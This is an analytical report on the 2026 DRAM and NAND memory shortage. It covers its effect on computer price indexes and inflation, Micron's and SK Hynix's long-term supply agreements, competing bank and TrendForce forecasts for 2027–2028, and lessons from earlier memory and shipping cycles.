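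The US has no official figure for the year to October because the 2025 government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting data in October 2025. CBS News reported that "computers, software and accessories" had risen more than 28% in the year to September, but this probably refers to computer software and accessories, a much smaller category that makes up 0.03% of the consumer price index. Computer prices would have had to jump about 20% in June and July alone to rise that much over the year.

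#### How quality adjustment changes the figures

Computers usually improve every year, so statisticians try to compare prices for the same quality. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts PCs into high-end, mainstream and economy models. When it replaces an old model in its sample with a new one of the same level, it uses current part prices to adjust for differences in the processor, memory, storage, video card and monitor, as its *Measuring Price Change in the CPI* explains.

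Suppose an $800 laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory replaces an $800 model with 16, and the missing memory is worth $60. The bureau would in effect compare the new price with $740 and record an increase of 8%. If the missing memory had been worth only $20, as it might have been before the shortage, the bureau would have recorded an increase of less than 3%.

The bureau also adjusts for added memory. If the new laptop costs $900 and has 8 gigabytes more than the old one, the bureau compares $900 with $860, which is the old price of $800 plus $60 for the extra memory. It records an increase of about 5%, although the customer pays 12.5% more.

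A weaker product can therefore raise the index if it enters the sample and the bureau accounts for the missing parts. A postponed purchase doesn't raise it. The bureau compares PCs of the same level, so the index also doesn't rise when a buyer switches from an economy PC to a mainstream one because the shop no longer sells the cheaper model. This is one reason IDC's average prices rose so much more than the US index. South Korea may adjust for quality differently, so the gap between the Korean and US figures doesn't necessarily mean that Korean shops passed on more of the cost.

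#### The effect on overall inflation

Computers and peripherals make up 0.32% of the US index, so even an increase as large as South Korea's would add only 0.08 percentage points to inflation. Overall US inflation was 3.7% in September, and most of the recent acceleration came from fuel after the war with Iran began, according to AP's *Inflation worsened last month to 3.7%*.

In June, Bloomberg Economics made a much larger estimate: memory would add 0.4 points to US inflation, with the effect peaking in February 2027. Computers, software, phones and similar goods make up 0.75% of the index, so their prices would have to rise by more than 50% to add that much on their own. Those prices rose 1.4% between July and October. The estimate therefore depends on large increases still to come, or on memory raising the prices of many other goods, such as cars. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve,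 and Alberto Musalem, head of the St Louis Fed, have also linked the AI boom to higher prices, but the 0.4-point estimate is a private forecast.

### Tariffs, exchange rates and other causes

US import prices exclude tariffs, so tariffs can't explain the 27% rise in the table. Richter (2026), in *Second Wave of Inflation*, calculated the rise from official data, estimating the missing October 2025 value from the months on either side. The category also includes processors for AI data centers, so the 27% doesn't measure how much the price of imported laptops rose.

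IDC reports average phone prices in dollars, so a fall in the dollar raises the average even if prices in euros or yen stay the same. Other parts, including processors and capacitors, also became more expensive, and IDC attributes part of the fall in demand to the weaker economy. Households that were paying more for gasoline had less to spend on phones, regardless of memory prices.

None of the market-wide figures separates these causes, so they don't show what share of memory makers' price increases customers paid. Popal and colleagues report that more phone brands were passing on the cost and that prices were rising faster than IDC had expected. These findings and the growth in total spending suggest that customers paid a large share of the increases.

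### Data centers and South Korea

Hyperscalers also paid more for memory, and their spending rose by far more in dollars than that of phone and PC companies. About two-thirds of the past year's increase in Micron's quarterly revenue came from its two data center units, and just over a fifth came from the unit that sells to phone and PC companies. Data centers were also buying a growing share of the output, so not all of their extra spending came from higher prices. If cloud companies pass the cost on to their customers, households may eventually pay some of it through software and online services, which device price statistics don't cover.

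South Koreans paid much more for computers, but their country also gained from the boom through bonuses for chip workers and taxes on chip profits. Samsung's third-quarter net profit was about 32 trillion won ($24 billion) lower than its operating profit. Tax probably accounts for most of the difference, though interest and other items also affect it, and Samsung pays some of its tax abroad.

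## Forecasts of how long the shortage will last

In late 2026 most forecasters expected DRAM to stay scarce in 2027 and to cost more than in 2026. They disagreed mainly about 2028, when several new memory factories should be producing in volume.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 10 May | Prices and sales volumes may keep rising | Same |
| Micron | 30 September | Supply much tighter than in 2026 | Same |
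| KB Securities | November | DRAM prices up 40%, NAND prices up 30% | – |
| Nomura | November | Demand grows faster than supply | Same |
| Morgan Stanley | 9 November | Higher profits than it had forecast before | Supply begins to catch up |
| Goldman Sachs | 22 November | DRAM supply 5.1% short | DRAM supply 1.2% short, prices down about 20% |
| BNP Paribas | 24 November | Supply and demand near balance by midyear | – |
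| TrendForce, base case | 27 November | DRAM price rises shrink, then may stop | DRAM prices fall from the first quarter |
| TrendForce, pessimistic case | 27 November | DRAM prices fall from the fourth quarter | Larger falls |

Micron's forecast is for its financial years, so its 2028 ends around the beginning of September 2028.

### Why a 40% price rise and a plateau can both be right

KB Securities' forecast of a 40% rise, which Choi reports, compares the whole of 2027 with the whole of 2026. DRAM was much cheaper in early 2026 than at the end of the year, which makes the forecast sound far more optimistic than TrendForce's expectation that price rises will fade out.

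Even if DRAM contract prices stopped rising on 1 January 2027 and stayed at their fourth-quarter level all year, the 2027 average would be about 30% higher than the 2026 average. On an index where the average contract price in the third quarter of 2026 is 100, TrendForce's estimates and press reports of an 80% rise in the second quarter put the price at about 48 in the first quarter, 87 in the second and 112 in the fourth. The average for 2026 is then about 87, compared with 112 for 2027.

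The brokerage GF Securities expects prices to rise 6% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% in the second and not at all after that, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* That works out to an annual increase of about 40%, the same as KB's figure. But GF Securities also expects prices to halve in 2028, so KB's figure is weak evidence for a supercycle.

TrendForce and KB disagree about NAND prices in 2027. TrendForce expects contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter and to decline from the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). It forecasts that NAND revenue will grow 29% for the year. If shipments grow by about 25%, the average price would be about 3% higher than in 2026, whereas KB forecasts a 30% rise.

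### The case for a long shortage

In May, JPMorgan strategists including Mixo Das argued that memory prices would keep rising because AI demand exceeded supply, inventories were low, and customers had reserved HBM for several quarters ahead. They thought prices and sales volumes could continue to rise in 2027 and 2028. Michael Brown of the broker Pepperstone told Bloomberg that people close to the industry thought the shortage might last in some form until 2030, The Straits Times reported.

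Micron has since provided stronger evidence. By 30 September, its customers had committed to buying more than 75% of its output for calendar 2027, and most of its negotiations were about 2028, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点，物理AI将成下一个爆发点*. It had also signed agreements for most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices than in 2026. Rooprai reports in *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected supply to be "much tighter" in the next two financial years.

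Buyers have backed this view with money, increasing their deposits and other financial guarantees to Micron from $22 billion in June to $32 billion in September. Some also asked for supply beyond 2030. Companies that expected a glut in 2028 would have little reason to commit cash to a memory maker.

Orders can still exaggerate demand. In a shortage, buyers have an incentive to order more than they need because they expect to receive only part of what they order. Deposits and binding contracts make over-ordering more expensive, but they don't prevent a cloud company from overestimating how many data centers it will have finished by 2028.

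### What long-term agreements fix

Most of the long-term agreements that memory makers have described fix the quantity but let the price change. Micron has published the most detail. Its agreements usually run to the end of 2030, and customers have to pay for an agreed quantity each year whether or not they take the chips, according to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. In the largest agreements, the price has a floor and a ceiling, and the ceiling is about the market price in the second quarter of 2026. A smaller group of agreements has either fixed prices or no price limits.

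Buyers can therefore renegotiate the price every quarter between the floor and the ceiling, but they can't reduce the quantity. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told analysts that no clause allows a customer to withdraw. If a customer doesn't buy what it promised, Micron can deduct money from its deposit, and the customer still owes the rest. Customers that keep to the agreement get their deposits back, mostly in the second half of the term.

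By two estimates, memory prices could halve before the price floor began to protect Micron. Micron says its gross margin at the floor would be well above the peak of any earlier cycle, which was in the low 60s percent. Its margin last quarter was 87%. If costs per chip stayed the same and the floor gave a margin of 65%, the floor price would be about 63% below Micron's average price that quarter. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, estimated that the earlier peak margin would correspond to about $700 for a server memory module then selling for $1,500. Micron wouldn't discuss specific prices.

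Micron's guaranteed revenue is also small compared with its current sales. By September it had 26 agreements, including extensions, worth at least $150 billion. Spread evenly until the end of 2030, that is about $35 billion a year, or roughly a sixth of Micron's annual sales at its latest quarterly rate. The company expects to receive much more, because the $150 billion is calculated at the lowest prices the agreements allow.

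The ceilings also limit what Micron can gain from further price rises. Micron expects about 40% of its revenue to come from sales at fixed prices or with ceilings near mid-2026 levels once it has signed all the agreements it plans. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley said some investors thought the company was capping its prices.

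SK Hynix has less protection from falling prices. It has agreements with 14 major customers for more than half of its planned output in 2027 and 2028, but the prices follow the market, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley, Nomura sharply differ on AI chip outlook*.

Some evidence suggests that the quantities are binding in practice. When Chinese cloud companies reduced their planned server DRAM purchases for 2027, they cut orders outside their long-term agreements, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂*. But these agreements haven't been through a slump yet. In a glut, a memory maker might renegotiate with a large customer rather than sue it, and a bankrupt cloud company couldn't pay in full.

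### The case for lower prices in 2028

Morgan Stanley analyst Shawn Kim said the market's most important debate was whether memory makers could avoid a "profit cliff" in 2028. But he raised his profit forecasts for Samsung and SK hynix for both 2027 and 2028, according to 이, in *'반도체 저승사자' 모건스탠리 또 경고…'30만 전자·160만 닉스' 전망*. He expects Samsung to make an operating profit of 688 trillion won in 2027, about 60% more than four times its record third-quarter profit.

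Kim became more pessimistic about the following years, lowering his forecast of SK Hynix's average operating margin for 2029 to 2035 from 53% to 28%. He expected new memory factories to add supply from late 2027, Chinese companies to produce more, and competition in HBM to increase. He also expected data center projects totaling about 5 gigawatts to be delayed from 2028 to 2029.

Goldman Sachs expects the DRAM shortage to shrink from 5.1% in 2027 to 1.2% in 2028, and prices of both conventional DRAM and NAND to fall by about 20% in 2028. It attributes this to CXMT's expansion and slower demand from PC and phone makers, The Korea Times reports. Earlier in November, Goldman predicted that investment in AI infrastructure would rise from $1.3 trillion in 2027 to $2 trillion in 2028, according to Segye Ilbo, so its forecast of a smaller shortage doesn't depend on a collapse in AI spending.

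A 20% price fall would hurt memory makers much less than a return to the losses of 2023. If Micron's prices fell by 20% from their latest level while its shipments and costs stayed the same, its operating profit would fall by about 25%.

The earliest forecast comes from BNP Paribas, whose analyst Karl Ackerman expects supply and demand for both DRAM and NAND to be close to balance by mid-2027. Tyagi, in *SNDK, MU, WDC, Other Memory Stocks Rally*, reports that Ackerman's reasons include new factory capacity, uncertainty about the hyperscalers' plans for 2028, and Nvidia's decision to use less HBM in its Vera Rubin Ultra systems. Each bit of HBM that Nvidia doesn't buy could free capacity for at least three bits of other DRAM.

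TrendForce published two scenarios because it couldn't tell how much recent political and financial news would reduce demand. In the base case, DRAM contract prices fall across the board from the first quarter of 2028, as consumer electronics companies can't afford further price increases and growth in server shipments slows. In the pessimistic case, prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027, as server makers cut their orders and the whole supply chain starts using up its inventories. This case also assumes that smaller cloud companies invest less or merge, and that the United States tightens its export controls further. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* gives the assumptions behind both cases.

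GF Securities forecasts the largest fall in DRAM prices. In its most likely scenario, the contract price drops 50%, from $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028. Its other two scenarios are falls of 25% and 75%.

Even these declines would leave memory expensive for device makers. Compounding TrendForce's quarterly estimates and GF's forecast for 2027 puts the average DRAM contract price in 2027 at about seven times its level in the third quarter of 2025. The price would still be nearly six times that level after the 20% fall that Goldman forecasts, about three and a half times after a 50% fall, and almost twice after a 75% fall. These multiples are rough because they combine estimates from several sources, but under most of these forecasts, memory costs for companies such as HP and Nintendo would not return to their old level in 2028.

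### New factories and Chinese supply

Micron expects the first wafers from one new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and from a second in late 2028. A plant it bought at Tongluo, in Taiwan, should also begin contributing in mid-2027. Manish Bhatia, Micron's chief operating officer, said a new factory needs a few quarters before it has a "meaningful impact on the market", according to The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*.

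TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) also forecasts no large amounts of new output before 2028. Optimists and pessimists therefore largely agree on when supply will increase. In June, Micron predicted a gradual improvement in 2028 but also expected demand to keep growing strongly.

The shortages in these forecasts are small compared with the price changes they cause. In July TrendForce estimated that DRAM supply in 2026 was only 1 to 2% short of demand, though prices rose several-fold that year. KB expects demand to grow 25% in 2027 and supply 18%, which would widen a shortage of that size to about 7%. Goldman's figure for 2027 is similar. Goldman also forecasts a small shortage in 2028, but it would become a slight surplus if demand were just 2% lower than Goldman expects.

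CXMT could make a difference of that size. It has about 9% of DRAM revenue, so if its share of output is similar, expanding production by half would add 4 or 5% to world supply. Its chips compete most directly in ordinary DRAM for PCs and phones, and could reduce prices there even if HBM stayed scarce. But US export controls limit CXMT's access to advanced equipment, and analysts cited by International Business Times think the established memory makers still have a large technical lead in HBM.

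### Cloud budgets and Chinese orders

High memory prices could eventually reduce demand from the largest cloud companies. In August TrendForce forecast that these companies would increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It expected memory to take 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%*, 2026).

Those forecasts imply that in 2027 the cloud companies would spend more than twice as much on memory as in 2026, but about 10% less on processors, buildings and power equipment combined. If their total spending in 2025 is set to 100, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would account for 93 and then 202, leaving 105 for everything else in 2026 and 95 in 2027. Since a data center needs all of these, the companies would have to either raise their budgets further or spend less on memory than TrendForce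 expected. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America has called high memory prices a tax on the growth of data center investment. In June, he put memory's share of AI infrastructure spending at about 35%, well below TrendForce's figure, so the size of the burden is uncertain. TrendForce noted in July that some cloud companies were already spending more cash than they earned.

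Chinese demand for memory weakened in the last quarter of 2026. This made little difference to DRAM demand overall, because North American cloud companies bought most of what Chinese companies gave up. But Chinese cuts to NAND orders were larger than the growth in North American orders. Chinese cloud companies couldn't get enough AI processors, so they needed fewer enterprise SSDs. PC and phone makers were also planning to put less storage in their 2027 models.

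American companies' willingness to buy the spare DRAM is good evidence that the shortage was still real in November, but it also means the market depends more than before on a few buyers in one country. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* lists several threats to these buyers' plans, including opposition to new data centers after the midterm elections. Nvidia might also reduce its funding of neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power.

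### What happened in earlier memory cycles

Memory prices previously peaked in 2018 and 2021, and the industry's sales held up into 2022. The table compares Samsung and Micron in those two cycles. The chip is the same 8-gigabit DDR4 type that cost $28 on contract in November 2026.

| | 2017–2019 cycle | 2021–2023 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's shares peaked | November 2017 | January 2021 |
| Samsung's operating profit peaked | July–September 2018, at 17.6 trillion won | July–September 2021, at 15.8 trillion won |
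| Micron's shares peaked | Around the end of May 2018 | January 2022 |
| Micron's quarterly revenue peaked | Quarter to August 2018, at $8.4 billion | Quarter to early June 2022, at $8.6 billion |
| DDR4 contract price | About $8.20 in September 2018, under $3 by July 2019 | $4.10 in September 2021, $1.30 two years later |

In all four cases the shares peaked before profit did. Samsung's shares started falling about eight to ten months before its profit did, and Micron's only a few months before. But shares didn't always peak before memory prices. Micron's peaked in January 2022, after DRAM contract prices had started to fall.

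Samsung's and Micron's shares fell in the second half of 2026 while profits were still rising, which fits this pattern. If the pattern repeated exactly, profits would peak between late 2026 and the spring of 2027. Micron expects its revenue to grow in every quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ends around the start of September 2027. For that to happen, this boom would have to continue for longer after the fall in Micron's shares than earlier booms did after similar falls.

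Two cycles are too few to establish a rule, and shares can also fall when a boom is not about to end. Micron lost a fifth of its value in ten days in November 2025, and most of the boom came after that.

Morgan Stanley's record is similarly mixed. It warned of falling NAND prices in November 2017 and of a memory "winter" in August 2021, and both times a downturn followed. A year after the second warning, Samsung's shares had fallen from more than 70,000 won to between 50,000 and 60,000. In September 2024 the bank warned of another winter and predicted that HBM supply in 2025 would exceed demand by 66.7%. According to 高's *大摩腰斬SK海力士目標價喊「凜冬將至」 業界批：太過悲觀*, critics replied that memory makers produce HBM for specific customers and had already sold their 2025 output. A month later SK Hynix reported record profits, and Morgan Stanley admitted it had misjudged the near-term market.

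Jian Shi Cortesi, a fund manager at GAM, said in February that memory cycles normally lasted three to four years and that this one had already exceeded earlier cycles in length and size, according to The Business Times. The boom's length alone doesn't show whether the old pattern has ended, as believers in a supercycle could argue, or a downturn is overdue.

#### Evidence from shipping

In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), Harvard economists Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied ships that carry bulk cargo such as coal and grain. When shipping earnings were high, buyers paid high prices for used ships and companies ordered many new ones. People who invested at those times earned low returns.

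The two economists attribute this to two mistakes by shipowners, who expected strong demand to last longer than it did and paid too little attention to the new ships their competitors were ordering. Ships take a long time to build, so those that optimistic owners had ordered arrived later and all at once. In the economists' model, fairly small errors in expectations could produce large swings in prices and investment.

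The memory industry has the same combination of high profits, long construction times and heavy investment as shipping. Micron plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, according to Asianet Newsable, after investing $27.4 billion in all of 2026. If Samsung, SK Hynix and CXMT are making similar plans for the same expected demand, they could repeat the shipowners' mistake.

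The comparison has limits. Shipping has many small owners, while three companies earn 87% of DRAM revenue and can easily follow one another's construction plans. Micron's customers also share some of its risk through their agreements. Memory companies' shares fell by about half while profits were rising, so investors weren't simply assuming that high earnings would last. The study is a better guide to what might go wrong with factory investment than to whether memory shares were too expensive in December 2026.

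### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts made before the spring of 2026 were usually too low. In December 2025, brokerages expected Samsung to make an operating profit of 108 to 116 trillion won in 2026, according to *Samsung, SK hynix profit to reach $68 billion each on AI supercycle* (Lee, 2025). The company made about 254 trillion won in the first nine months of the year. In February 2026, Vivian Pai of Fidelity thought supply might stay tight for the rest of the year, and it did.

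DRAM contract prices kept rising through November, as JPMorgan had forecast in May. The bank's forecast for 2027 and 2028 cannot be checked yet. The May forecast was not a useful guide to share prices, which fell sharply even though contract prices rose.

From the summer onward, some forecasts were too high. In July, Morgan Stanley's Moore expected memory prices to rise at least 25% in the third quarter, according to Herald Business' *Morgan Stanley calls memory chip pullback a buying opportunity*. TrendForce estimated that quarter's rise in DRAM prices at 13–18%. Moore also expected the shortage to last through 2028 and called the fall in memory shares a buying opportunity. Micron's shares recovered to more than $1,000 by October, then fell below $600 in November.

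TrendForce has also lowered its forecast for DRAM prices in 2027. In July it expected the shortage to grow that year and prices to keep rising. On 18 November it predicted small rises throughout 2027, including 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A week later it said prices might be flat in the second half. GF Securities cut its forecast from four quarterly price rises in 2027 to two.

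The industry statistics body WSTS, however, has raised its forecast for the world chip market in 2027 to $2.6 trillion, from $1.9 trillion at midyear. It expects memory revenue to grow by 50%, onvista reports. The forecast covers a year in which most analysts still expect high prices, so it gives little indication of what will happen in 2028.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Memory makers benefit when buyers believe the shortage will last, because worried customers accept higher prices and sign longer agreements. Digitec's *Trendforce* makes this point about Micron and about SK Hynix, which expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Jason Chen, the head of Acer, went further and accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. But Acer buys memory, so Chen benefits if suppliers' warnings look unreliable.

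Micron will lose money on its new factories if demand disappears, so its spending shows that it takes its own forecast seriously. Its executives could still be wrong, as the shipowners were.

Banks earn fees from share trading and from raising money for companies, which can make their analysts reluctant to recommend selling. Morgan Stanley kept its positive ratings on SK Hynix and Samsung when it cut its price targets. On 4 December the reduced targets were still 28% and 64% above the companies' share prices, and Goldman's were 60% and 85% above them. The two banks' warnings had alarmed investors in November, but both banks were more optimistic about the shares than the market was. Nomura, which expected demand to outgrow supply through 2028, had targets two to three times as high as Morgan Stanley's.

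### Where the two views part

The first major disagreement is about how many data centers companies will open in 2028. Morgan Stanley cut its forecast of growth in new data center capacity that year from 21% to 9%, and expects 20% growth in 2029. Nomura thinks stricter US permit rules will delay or relocate projects but not cancel them. Delays alone could still lower memory prices if new chip factories opened on schedule but the data centers meant to use their chips were unfinished.

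Optimists also assume that cloud companies will keep paying current prices. Micron argues that AI systems perform better with more memory, so customers will keep wanting it as they expand. Pessimists think that budgets, power supplies or lenders will limit that expansion. Who is right depends partly on how much AI companies earn.

The main uncertainty about supply is how much ordinary DRAM the new factories will add once some of their capacity goes to HBM. Micron expects HBM demand to grow faster than demand for other DRAM through 2028, and each generation of HBM uses more wafer capacity per bit. BNP Paribas sees a risk of weaker HBM demand because Nvidia has decided to use less HBM per system. Faster growth at CXMT would add supply in either case.

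Micron's and TrendForce's forecasts will be easiest to compare between September 2027 and August 2028, Micron's 2028 financial year. Micron expects supply to be much tighter in that period than it was in 2026. TrendForce's base case is that DRAM contract prices will be flat at the start of the period and fall from January 2028. A shortage could coincide with slower price rises, because TrendForce's forecast covers conventional DRAM while Micron's also includes HBM and NAND, but a general fall in DRAM prices in early 2028 would be hard to reconcile with Micron's forecast.
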